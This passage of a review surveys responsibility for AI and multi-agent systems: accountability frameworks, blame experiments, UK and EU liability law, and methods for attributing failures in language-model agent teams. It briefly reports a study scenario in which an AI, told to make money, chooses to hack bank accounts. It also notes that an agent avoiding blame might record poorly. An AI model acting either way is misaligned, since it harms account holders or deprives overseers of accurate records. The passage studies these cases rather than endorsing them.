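This rule contradicts the junction paper, where nobody is accountable for a task they could not do. It gives agents a good reason to check their abilities before accepting a goal, but it is harsh on an agent that had no way to check.

Later work implemented the accountability relation in software. *Accountability in Multi-Agent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2023) formalises the stages of the relation and how an account changes an agent's goals, and illustrates this in JaCaMo, a platform for programming organisations of agents. Cranefield and Oren describe an earlier extension of JaCaMo that attaches a recovery strategy to each kind of account, so that a reported failure triggers a response.

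### Accountability in a hospital

Chopra and Singh, in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, start from people and organisations, and from the expectations that they may legitimately have of one another. They distinguish four kinds of requirement, of which the first has two forms:

| Requirement | Who must explain a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to do something | whoever made the promise | A department promises the hospital to report free beds |
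| Commitment that a claim is true | whoever made the claim | A nurse who signals a cardiac arrest vouches that the patient has had one |
| Authorization | whoever granted it | One department lets another upload patient reports at any time |
| Prohibition | whoever it binds | An employee must not reveal confidential information |
| Power | whoever granted it | The hospital lets staff decline work beyond their capacity |

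An authorization puts the burden of explanation on whoever grants it. If the first department authorizes the second to upload a report and the system refuses the upload, the first department has to explain why.

Chopra and Singh apply the scheme to a published study of a 501-bed hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year. Transfers from the emergency department to neurosciences were often slow. Staff on the receiving ward complained that laboratory work was incomplete, but the emergency department's charge nurse did not think her department was responsible for the patients' condition on arrival. Reports had to wait until a ward nurse was free to take them, and by then the sender had sometimes forgotten important details. Some nurses also hid free beds near the end of a shift to avoid an hour of tedious work.

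Under the scheme, the emergency department has a commitment to each patient to complete the laboratory work, and it is authorized to upload its reports without waiting. These are good remedies, because unclear duties and a clumsy procedure caused the trouble. The remedy for hidden beds is weaker. The ward has a commitment to the hospital to report free beds, but the nurses still face the same hour of work. Chopra and Singh concede that a commitment does not guarantee compliance and only gives the hospital grounds for demanding an explanation. They analyzed the scheme on paper and did not try it in the hospital.

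The definition excludes punishment because breaking a requirement can be right. A doctor who misses a routine appointment to attend an emergency has broken a commitment, but can give an account that may increase the patient's trust.

Only people and organisations can give accounts in this scheme. When the records software fails to notify a nurse of a transfer, the firm or department that operates it must explain the failure. Baldoni and colleagues, however, let software agents give accounts to one another. The two ideas are compatible, since a program can supply the explanation while an organisation answers for it.

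### Accounts that lead to changes

Cranefield and Oren want software to take part in the whole process, including the argument that follows an explanation. They divide the process into three phases, following research on public administration. The account-giver first reports what it did, then debates the report with the account-taker. Finally, the account-taker reaches a judgment, which may lead to a penalty, compensation or a change of rules.

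In a fictional example, robots from several countries help after an earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late. Meanwhile, wounded people get much worse. The human operator asks why the robot didn't request a new aerial map. It replies that its rules allow this only when the mission is urgent and the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to fly more often by postponing their maintenance. A few days later, several drones fail for lack of maintenance. The operator's supervisor then asks for an explanation and introduces a rule that operators must consult a technician first.

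The first account showed a bad rule that no calculation of shares of responsibility would have revealed, but the remedy caused the next failure. Cranefield and Oren recognise the wider danger that each inquiry adds another layer of procedure, and suggest aiming remedies at the agents that need them.

The paper also discusses excuses. Any agent can blame bad luck, so whoever holds it to account needs a standard of acceptable risk. A city that builds its drains for the worst storm in 20 years can justify that choice after a worse storm if other cities build to the same standard. Agents also have to record enough to explain themselves later, including the options they considered and their reasons for choosing. An agent that wants to avoid blame has a reason to record poorly, so it would be safer for a separate component to keep the records. The paper sets out a research agenda and proposes a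 simulated testbed, but does not report building one.

Experiments with teams of language models show that reporting failures is not enough. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares ways of organising such teams on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. GPTSwarm, an existing method, scored 95.2% for communicating and 95.0% for monitoring, but only 32.5% for intervening when something went wrong and 37.8% for fulfilling its responsibilities. The new mechanism, which makes responsibility explicit for both the agent that delegates a task and the agent that accepts it, scored well on all four measures.

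Methods with higher responsibility scores also did better on the tasks, but this could simply mean that better-organised teams do better at everything. Experiments that remove one part of the mechanism at a time are more informative. Without explicit responsibility for the delegating agent, the system's two reported scores were 60.4 and 68.5. Without it for the agent that accepted the task, they were lower still, at 50.4 and 65.0.

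## How the measures compare with human judgement and the law

Jurors, insurers and regulators who used a formal measure of responsibility would also have their own ideas about who is to blame. Psychologists have compared several of the measures with ordinary people's judgements and found which parts of the theory match them.

### Blame in team games

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes an experiment from 2010. Each participant joined a team with three hypothetical players, and everyone had to estimate quickly how many triangles a complicated figure contained. Under one rule, the team lost if anybody's estimate was off by more than two. Participants then rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10. The more players exceeded the limit, the less participants blamed each one, as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicts.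 But participants also gave more blame to a player who was off by four than to one who was off by three, although the measure assigns both the same degree.

People could produce the first result by dividing a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. To rule this out, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, described a team whose members were not interchangeable. The team won if C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did. The table shows how much students blamed A, who failed in every case, for the team's loss. They rated blame from 1 to 7 in the first experiment (83 students) and from 0 to 10 in the second (61 students).

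| Who succeeded | Changes needed to make A decisive | A's degree | Blame, first experiment | Blame, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B | 3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | – | 6.95 |

The students blamed A less when B succeeded, since B had then done the job that A failed to do. C's success alone made no significant difference, contrary to the prediction. If the students had merely divided the blame, B's success and C's would have affected A's blame equally.

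When all four players failed, each had a degree of 1/3, but the students blamed C and D more than A and B. Their judgement is better than the measure here, because the team can win without A but not without C. The degree does not reflect that the smallest number of changes can make C decisive in two ways but A in only one.

The Shapley value ranks the players correctly but exaggerates the difference. If only C succeeds, D's Shapley share of the loss is 2/3 and A's is 1/6, but students in the second experiment rated D's blame at 7.07 and A's at 6.00. The students were not dividing a fixed total, so no formula whose shares must add up to 1 can reproduce their ratings, though such a formula may still be the right way to split a bill.

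Lagnado and colleagues explained the extra blame by how critical a player seemed before the game. In their simple rule, a player is fully critical if the team cannot win without them, while players who can replace one another share criticality equally. They asked 40 people online to rate player A in various teams, first for criticality and then for responsibility. With criticality held constant, the average responsibility rating rose from 48 out of 100 when A was two changes away from being decisive to at least 82 when A was decisive. With the degree held at 1/2, the average rating rose from 25 to 66 when A was more critical.

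Across all the games, the degree alone had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A weighted combination of degree and criticality reached 0.90. The exact fractions have less support, because a cruder measure that gives 1 to decisive players and 0 to everyone else did almost as well when combined with criticality, at 0.89.

In one comparison, criticality influenced participants' judgements more than the degree of responsibility did. Suppose four players all fail. If a single success would have won the game, each player was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the team needed all four to succeed, each has a degree of 1/4. Yet participants held player A more responsible in the game where all four had to succeed.

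Chockler and Halpern's separate degree of blame gets this order right. Suppose A thinks that each teammate has an even chance of success. In the first game, the team loses only if everyone fails, so A's expected responsibility for failing is 1/8. In the second, A's failure alone loses the game, and the expected responsibility is about 0.47. The mismatch is evidence against using the degree of responsibility to measure blame, but not against the theory as a whole.

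### Character, intention and effort

Later models include what an action reveals about the person. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) calculates responsibility from an action's causal role and what observers learn about the person's character. Sarah Wu ran three experiments in which one agent helped or hindered another, and the best model also combined causal role with the agent's apparent intentions.

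A court may have good reason to ignore character when it divides damages. But with a fleet of identical cars, what a crash reveals about the software can matter more than the crash itself, because every car runs the same software.

*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) found that people judging a joint task also consider effort, both how hard each agent tried and how hard it could have tried. The judgements of three language models depended mostly on how much each agent actually did, which the study calls force. *Actual or counterfactual?* (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and found that this difference from people appeared in judgements of failures rather than successes. An insurer who asked a language model to divide the blame for an accident might therefore get a different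 answer from a jury's.

Most of the formal accounts also leave out effort. In the cliff example, a man either pushes or does not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula comes closest to including effort, since it reduces blame when the alternative would have been harder.

### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In the most relevant cases, a person and a machine shared the driving. One was the main driver, and the other was a second driver who could override the first. In a "bad intervention", the second driver overrode a safe course and swerved into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing.

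Under the formal accounts, only the second driver is responsible for a bad intervention, and participants largely agreed. In the first study, they rated the driver who made the mistake at about 83 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility, and the other driver at about 19. Whether a driver was human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In a missed intervention, either driver could have saved the pedestrian by swerving. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 and an equal Shapley share. Participants, however, consistently blamed the person more:

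| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Short descriptions of a choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Mock newspaper articles | 2.6 |

This failure counts mainly against the judgements, because being human is not in itself a reason for more blame, although participants may have assumed that a person understood the danger better. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly, and suggest that legislators set safety standards instead. Their concern applies to crashes such as the one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, where a test car and its safety driver both failed to prevent a death. But the effect was smallest in the sample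 most like a jury pool, and a difference of 2.6 points would rarely change a verdict.

Participants also blamed a machine less when its partner was human. In the first study, the machine side's blame score was 68 when both drivers were machines, 57 when a machine drove and a person supervised, and 53 when a person drove and a machine supervised. This difference may not be a bias, because the manufacturer is responsible for both mistakes when both drivers are machines but for only one in a shared car.

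### Blaming AI agents and their users

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested a case in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for the user.

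A causal model with yes-or-no variables would treat both the user and the AI as but-for causes, because the hacking required the user's instruction and the AI's action. But participants thought the losses much less likely without the AI (16 out of 100) than without the user (38).

A second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about equally likely without the AI as without the user, but they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. The user's intention and the AI's apparent lack of freedom to refuse can explain this gap, but whether each was necessary for the outcome cannot. The paper reports recruiting 159 people but analysing data from 162.

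In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. A person who obeyed an AI's order to hack accounts scored 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed a person. A formal account of blameworthiness could justify this difference if, in its model, the person could refuse the order and the AI could not. But many AI systems can refuse such orders, so this justification does not apply to them.

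The list of agents affects people's judgements as well as formal shares. In the case where the AI chose to hack the accounts, the user's score for causing the losses fell from 51 to 25 when the description split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. If the losses required the user and both parts of the AI, the user's Shapley share would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, but the user's degree of responsibility would stay at 1.

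Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also reduced the user's rating, but left the AI's largely unchanged. The Shapley value would be lower for both. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because Carro and Lagnado compared separate studies with different participants.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg used a simulated car that a person and an AI took turns to drive. The person knew about road closures, and the AI knew about traffic. During the journey, the person decided who would drive the rest of the way. Fifty participants watched 16 journeys in which the car did not arrive in time and rated both partners.

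The best model for the person was based on whether the opposite decision would have succeeded and how much one would have expected the person to make it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings. For the AI, the time it had spent driving predicted the ratings much better (0.96) than a model based on whether the person would have arrived without the AI's help (0.64).

Participants differed widely in their judgements. The full model best described the average rating of the person, but it was the best model for only 3 of the 50 participants. For 21 of them, the best predictor was how long the person had driven. A formula can therefore fit the average judgement well but match the judgements of very few people on a jury. The counterfactual had a modest effect. Participants gave the person about 6.5 more points out of 100 when the opposite decision would have succeeded,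 with a 95% interval from −0.75 to 13.78.

### How much of a decision is the human's

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure how much of a decision comes from the human alone when a machine gives advice. If X is the human's choice and Y is the machine's recommendation, the human's share is

H(X|Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of X, a standard measure of how hard the choice is to predict. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. A person who always follows the machine scores 0, and one whose choices are unrelated to its advice scores 1.

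The scale between these extremes is uneven. If the machine recommends accepting half of all items and the person departs from its advice one time in ten, whichever way the advice goes, the person's share is already about 0.47.

The formula does not measure whether the choices are good, so a person who decides by tossing a coin scores 1. It also has the same difficulty as the but-for test when two causes are each sufficient. If a person and a machine would each classify every item correctly on their own, the person scores 0, because the machine's answer always predicts the person's.

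Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students rejected rectangles that seemed too long, and a red or green light showed them how a machine had classified each one. One machine classified 87% of items correctly, and the other 69%. For half the students, the long and short rectangles were so similar that they could have classified only about 69% correctly on their own. In a second experiment, 30 students did this harder task with two accurate machines, one of which was overcautious and flagged 65% of good items as defective.

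| Student's own ability | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate but overcautious | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured shares is 0.98, but the predictions are off by 17 percentage points on average. The errors are largest for weak students with an accurate machine. The prediction assumes that people use advice in the best possible way, but these students trusted themselves too much and would have done better by simply obeying the light. The errors therefore reflect the students' decisions rather than a fault in the formula, which also produced the measured shares. Even so, a designer should not rely on the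 predicted 12% to estimate a real operator's influence.

The students judged their own contributions fairly accurately. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares across the six groups.

The findings matter for laws that require human involvement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest "solely on automated processing". Douer and Meyer point out that adding a person does not ensure that the person contributes anything. An official who approves every recommendation has a share of responsibility of 0, even if the decision is formally theirs.

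### Naming the responsible party in advance

British law avoids much of this measurement by assigning responsibility before a car goes on the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity". According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, this will typically be the manufacturer or software developer. The entity must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the legal test for self-driving, and must have good repute and enough money to meet its obligations. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and resolving problems.

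The Act also protects the "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take over. This person is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives while its self-driving feature is on, but must respond when the car signals them to take control. They keep other duties, such as having insurance.

These arrangements resemble role responsibility and accountability for an assigned task. They also improve on Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that somebody volunteer to accept responsibility for a machine, because the company behind the car can change the car's software or stop using the car.

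The Act changes who has made a mistake in the missed interventions that Awad and colleagues studied. Under the Act, a vehicle is self-driving only if nobody has to watch the road in order to intervene immediately. A user-in-charge who fails to notice a pedestrian has therefore not neglected a duty to monitor the car. A driver using ordinary driver assistance still has that duty. To keep the distinction clear, the government has made regulations that restrict how companies market driver assistance. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, the regulations come into force on 7 January 2027.

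The government is also setting a standard of conduct, which formulas for blame require but do not include. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. An investigator could use such a standard to decide what a car should have noticed or done, instead of comparing its driving with the best possible driving.

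Much of the system is not yet running. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* gives 15 May 2026 as the start date for permits for automated passenger services, but CMS does not expect full implementation, including the authorisation of self-driving vehicles, until the second half of 2027.

A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation, and Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) lists it as already in force. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to wait for the companies to agree on a model of the crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

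### Several liable firms and one victim

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, also puts compensation first. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defects in their products, even if they were not careless. A victim can also claim from the maker of a defective component, and from the importer if the manufacturer is based outside the EU.

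The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it. Several rules make this easier:

- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.
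- If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The company can rebut each of the Directive's presumptions. These presumptions are the opposite of Triantafyllou and colleagues' Blackstone consistency, under which uncertainty never increases an agent's blame. The Directive's approach seems better for compensation, because the company usually controls the software and its records, while the victim has neither. Blackstone's principle is more suitable for criminal punishment.

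When several firms are liable for the same damage, the Directive allows the victim to hold them jointly and severally liable. The victim can demand the full amount from any one of them, but cannot recover more than that in total. The firm that pays can then claim contributions from the others under national law, although a manufacturer can agree by contract not to claim from a small software supplier.

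Suppose defects in both cars on the snow kept them from braking, and the crash cost a bystander €100,000. Mu and Najib gave these cars shares of 0.64 and 0.24 and assigned the remaining 0.12 to nobody. If each manufacturer paid only its own share, the bystander would receive €88,000 and bear the other €12,000. Under joint and several liability, either manufacturer may have to pay the whole €100,000. If the manufacturers then divided the cost in proportion to their shares, the first would pay about €72,700 and the second €27,300. If the second were bankrupt, the first would bear the entire cost. An error in the shares would then cost one manufacturer money but would not affect the bystander.

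For the victim's claim, the court therefore only has to decide whether each firm is liable. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can be misleading at this stage. If two defects were each enough to cause an injury, each would have a degree of 1/2, but neither firm could use that number to halve what it owed the victim. Lagnado and colleagues similarly point out that a murder sentence does not become shorter merely because several people took part.

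Liability to the victim is also not reduced because a third party helped cause the damage, but it can be reduced if the victim was partly at fault. A share of responsibility may therefore still matter to an injured passenger who had interfered with the brakes.

Numerical shares are more useful when the firms divide liability among themselves, but even then a measure of causal power is not enough. In England and Wales, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires courts to set a contribution that is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility. Judges consider both how much each party contributed to the damage and how seriously it was at fault.

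## Finding the responsible agent in teams of language models

Before a judge can weigh each party's contribution to some damage, somebody has to work out what each party did. If a team of language models did the work, the main evidence is a log that may run to dozens of messages with no obvious mistake. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks and software for finding which agent in such a team went wrong and at which step.

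### How a team works, and how it fails

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of these teams. Each agent runs a language model in a loop. It reads the current state, chooses an action, takes it, and stores the result. An action can be a message to another agent or a tool call, which is a command to other software, for example to run a search or make a payment. Agents have different roles, so one may write code while another reviews it, and they often share a memory. In the simplest teams, the agents take turns, and the log records which agent did what at each step.

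Suppose a garage uses four such agents to quote a price for servicing a customer's 40 cars. The current price is €250 per car, so the right quote is €10,000.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the price per car, the calculator for the total, and the checker to compare the result with the current price list |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the only price list in its folder, an undated one from last year, and reports €200 |
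| 3 | Calculator | Multiplies by 40 and reports €8,000 |
| 4 | Checker | Opens the current price list, but checks only the multiplication and approves the total |
| 5 | Planner | Sends the customer a binding quote for €8,000 |

The researcher made the first error, but the checker was in the best position to catch it because it had the correct price.

This team has no formal model like the ones for the junction or the cliff. The agents write free text, so nobody can list their possible actions, and the right action at step 2 might have been a different number, a question or a warning. The checker has no written strategy either, so the only way to find out what it would have done with a different message is to run it again, and it may respond differently to the same message each time.

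Errors also spread, as when the calculator did its sum correctly but still passed on a wrong figure. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), language-model agents can fail silently where an ordinary program would stop with an error message, and an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

### The decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned the problem into a task with a right answer, which is to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log of a failed run. A step is decisive if replacing its action with a correct one and letting the run continue would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

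This is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among several causes. It picks out the researcher at step 2, since a correct price there would have led to a correct quote. Like the but-for test, it identifies no one when either of two errors would be enough on its own to cause the failure. If the team had no checker and the calculator had also miscounted the cars as 30, neither error would be decisive. Runs with several errors are common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that in one collection of 143 logs, 81% had more than one marked error, and the average was about four.

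The definition also ignores whether the agent could have known the correct action. The researcher had only one price list, and it was undated.

In their own tests of single agents serving airline and retail customers, Naagarajan and Streif instead define the decisive step as the first action that puts the goal out of reach. In the garage's log, this is the planner's message at step 5, because until then somebody could still have corrected the quote. They found that most failing agents never take such an action but stop before the task is done. Replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). For the rest, the decisive step is by convention the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step.

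### Naming the step from the log

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams. Software had assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, and people had designed the teams for the other 58. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. The researchers then tried three ways of getting a language model to find them:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
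- **Step by step.** The model reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred, stopping at the first yes.
- **By halves.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. A log of 128 steps takes seven decisions.

Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, and reading it step by step worked best for naming the step. But a model that reads the garage's log in order has no basis for rejecting the €200 at step 2, because the current price first appears at step 4, so it would probably stop at step 4 and name the checker. Searching by halves is quick, but one early wrong choice permanently discards the half containing the error.

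Zhang and colleagues' headline scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Results for the step have since improved a good deal, as Naagarajan and Streif's figures show:

| Share of steps named correctly | Teams assembled by software | Teams designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Best method in the 2025 study | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Best rule that ignores the content of the log | 16% (always the first step) | 12% (always the last step) |
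| Best published result by October 2026 | 52% | 28% |

The middle row is needed to interpret the others. On the human-designed teams, the best method of 2025 did worse than always naming the last step. On some of Naagarajan and Streif's own customer-service runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, and no method they tested beat it. A raw accuracy figure for this task is therefore of little use unless the same table gives the score of the best simple rule of this kind.

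An alternative to prompting a general model is to train one specifically to find the cause of a failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *AgenTracer*, trained a fairly small model on failures whose causes they had established by replaying runs and planting errors, and it outperformed much larger models by up to 18.18%. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) uses an even lighter neural network that treats the log as a graph. Other methods give the model more structure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses rules to separate the step that introduces an error from the steps that pass it on. This method identified the responsible step more accurately, but on some longer logs it identified the responsible agent less accurately, perhaps because errors can spread in ways that the rules do not cover.

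All of these scores depend on the labels being right. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% by just one. Some of the disagreement was about method. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

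In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at this task than Who&When suggested, and that scores were low because it accepted only one right answer. They ranked steps by how many experts had marked them and compared this with a ranking from several runs of a model. The models did far better than chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 for teams assembled by software and 0.44 for teams designed by people, against 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. This supports only part of their conclusion, since 0.44 is a long way from 1. The experts may also have disagreed partly because some of them missed mistakes. The longer logs took each expert about half an hour, and two people can easily miss a mistake that a third notices.

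*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputes over labels by creating failures deliberately. Its pipeline exactly replays the successful beginning of a run and then injects an error, which has produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. These labels are much more reliable, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those agents make on their own.

### Running the failure again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should not rely on finished logs at all, because a reader of a log cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened in the same run. They want researchers to restore the system to its state just before the suspect step, change only the proposed cause, and let the agents continue.

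*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does something close to this. It treats a run as a causal model, has the agent decide again at one step, and reruns everything after it many times. Suppose the garage's checker notices the wrong price 70% of the time when it decides again. If the researcher decides again at step 2, it still reports €200, because it has only one list. But the checker also decides again, so the quote comes out right in 70% of the reruns, and step 2 appears to matter when it does not. Shah therefore names the latest step at which deciding again still changes the result. That is step 4, because at step 5 the planner just forwards the approved total.

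So three reasonable definitions pick out three different agents: the researcher, whose correction would have come earliest; the checker, who had the last real chance to change the result; and the planner, who made the error irreversible. Missing evidence doesn't explain the disagreement, since the log is complete and everyone can read it.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether it works, instead of searching for a single correct step. A model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The environment returns to the state before that action, the replacement takes effect, and the original agent continues from there five times. The "causal repair" is the success rate of these continuations minus that of a placebo, in which the original action is repeated at the same step and the agent again continues five times.

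One study tested 13 models on 62 failed runs in a simulated back office, where a single agent handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. The placebo was essential, because repeating the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a repair of 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

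Small differences in a diagnosis had large effects. In one run, the agent sent a customer a faulty email about compensation at step 43. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the placebo. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent failed every time, although it succeeded in three of five continuations without that change.

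The placebo also affects which step looks important. In the garage's log, giving the researcher the right price at step 2 makes the quote right every time. But the quote is already right in 70% of placebo runs from that step, because the checker gets another chance to catch the error, so the correction adds only 30 percentage points. Correcting the checker at step 4 adds 100 points, because the placebo there repeats the approval and the quote is always wrong. Canale and Soulis would leave this run out of their test, because they keep only failures that the agent rarely recovers from when it starts again. This makes the scores more stable, but excludes many failures in which another agent missed a mistake it usually catches.

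*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) reruns the task without changing anything and estimates each action's responsibility from how the runs vary. In the garage example, the researcher's €200 would appear in both successful and failed runs, while approval of the wrong total would appear only in failed ones, so the checker would look suspicious. The method doesn't need a correct action to substitute, but the correlation could mislead if some other event tended to occur alongside the approval.

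Replays are evidence only if the restored system matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using 24 saved states of a simulated system in which tools sometimes failed at random. They left out language models to isolate the effects of saving and restoring. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing copies with one another would not have exposed the problem, because copies restored from the same saved state always agreed. The saved state lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

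None of the differences changed the final result in that experiment, so the effect on real attributions is unknown. With commercial models, exact replay may be impossible because the same model can respond differently to the same text even at its most predictable setting. Shah deals with this by rerunning many times and reporting a range. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) deals with the separate question of which reconstructed runs are accurate enough for causal analysis. Nobody can resend a binding quote or a refund as a test, so Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools.

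### Sharing out a failed run

Naming a single decisive step describes a failure poorly when it took two mistakes, so Shah also computes Shapley values for the steps. In a test with a known answer, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when decided again. If both steps stay as they were, the run certainly fails. If both are decided again, it fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The Shapley values split this drop of 0.91 equally, giving each step 0.455, and Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Deciding again at one step at a time would give 0.91 for the first step, because the second is then decided again too, and 0.7 for the second, which add up to 1.61 rather than 0.91.

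Shah's players are steps, but the same calculation works for agents if all of an agent's steps count as one player. The result depends heavily on what replaces an agent's actual conduct:

| What replaces an agent's conduct | Researcher | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent decides again | 0 | 0.7 |
| The agent does the right thing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the researcher always reports €200, so having it decide again changes nothing. The missing 0.3 is not attributed to any agent, like part of the crash in the snow, because the checker would have overlooked the price 30% of the time anyway. In the second row, either agent alone could have prevented the wrong quote.

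Deleting an agent from the team is a poor test of responsibility here. Without the checker, the quote would still be €8,000, so the checker would seem to have had no effect. When an agent's fault is an omission, the test needs to compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

### A repair point is not a verdict

Canale and Soulis state that a successful repair need not identify the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment will fix the failure. An operator who needs the system running again may not care which fix the diagnosis proposes, but someone deciding who is liable for the mistake will.

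The four forms from the junction paper describe the garage's team more fully. The researcher was a cause of the wrong quote, but it was not blameworthy because it could not tell that its list was old. The calculator was not blameworthy either. The checker was accountable and blameworthy because it had the task of comparing prices, the ability to do it and the right list open. To reach this result, an investigator needs to know what each agent could see and what its instructions were, and a list of messages often omits both.

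Diagnosis also differs from blame in its use of hindsight. A diagnosing model has the full record of the run, including its failure, whereas blame depends on what an agent could have known at the time. A step that is easy to find afterwards may not have been easy to catch during the run. Canale and Soulis had four models diagnose 62 failures afterwards and also supervise the same runs live, with one chance to intervene and no knowledge of how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score was 45.2 points afterwards and 30.6 live. The other three models showed no reliable difference, so the gap may be peculiar to one model.

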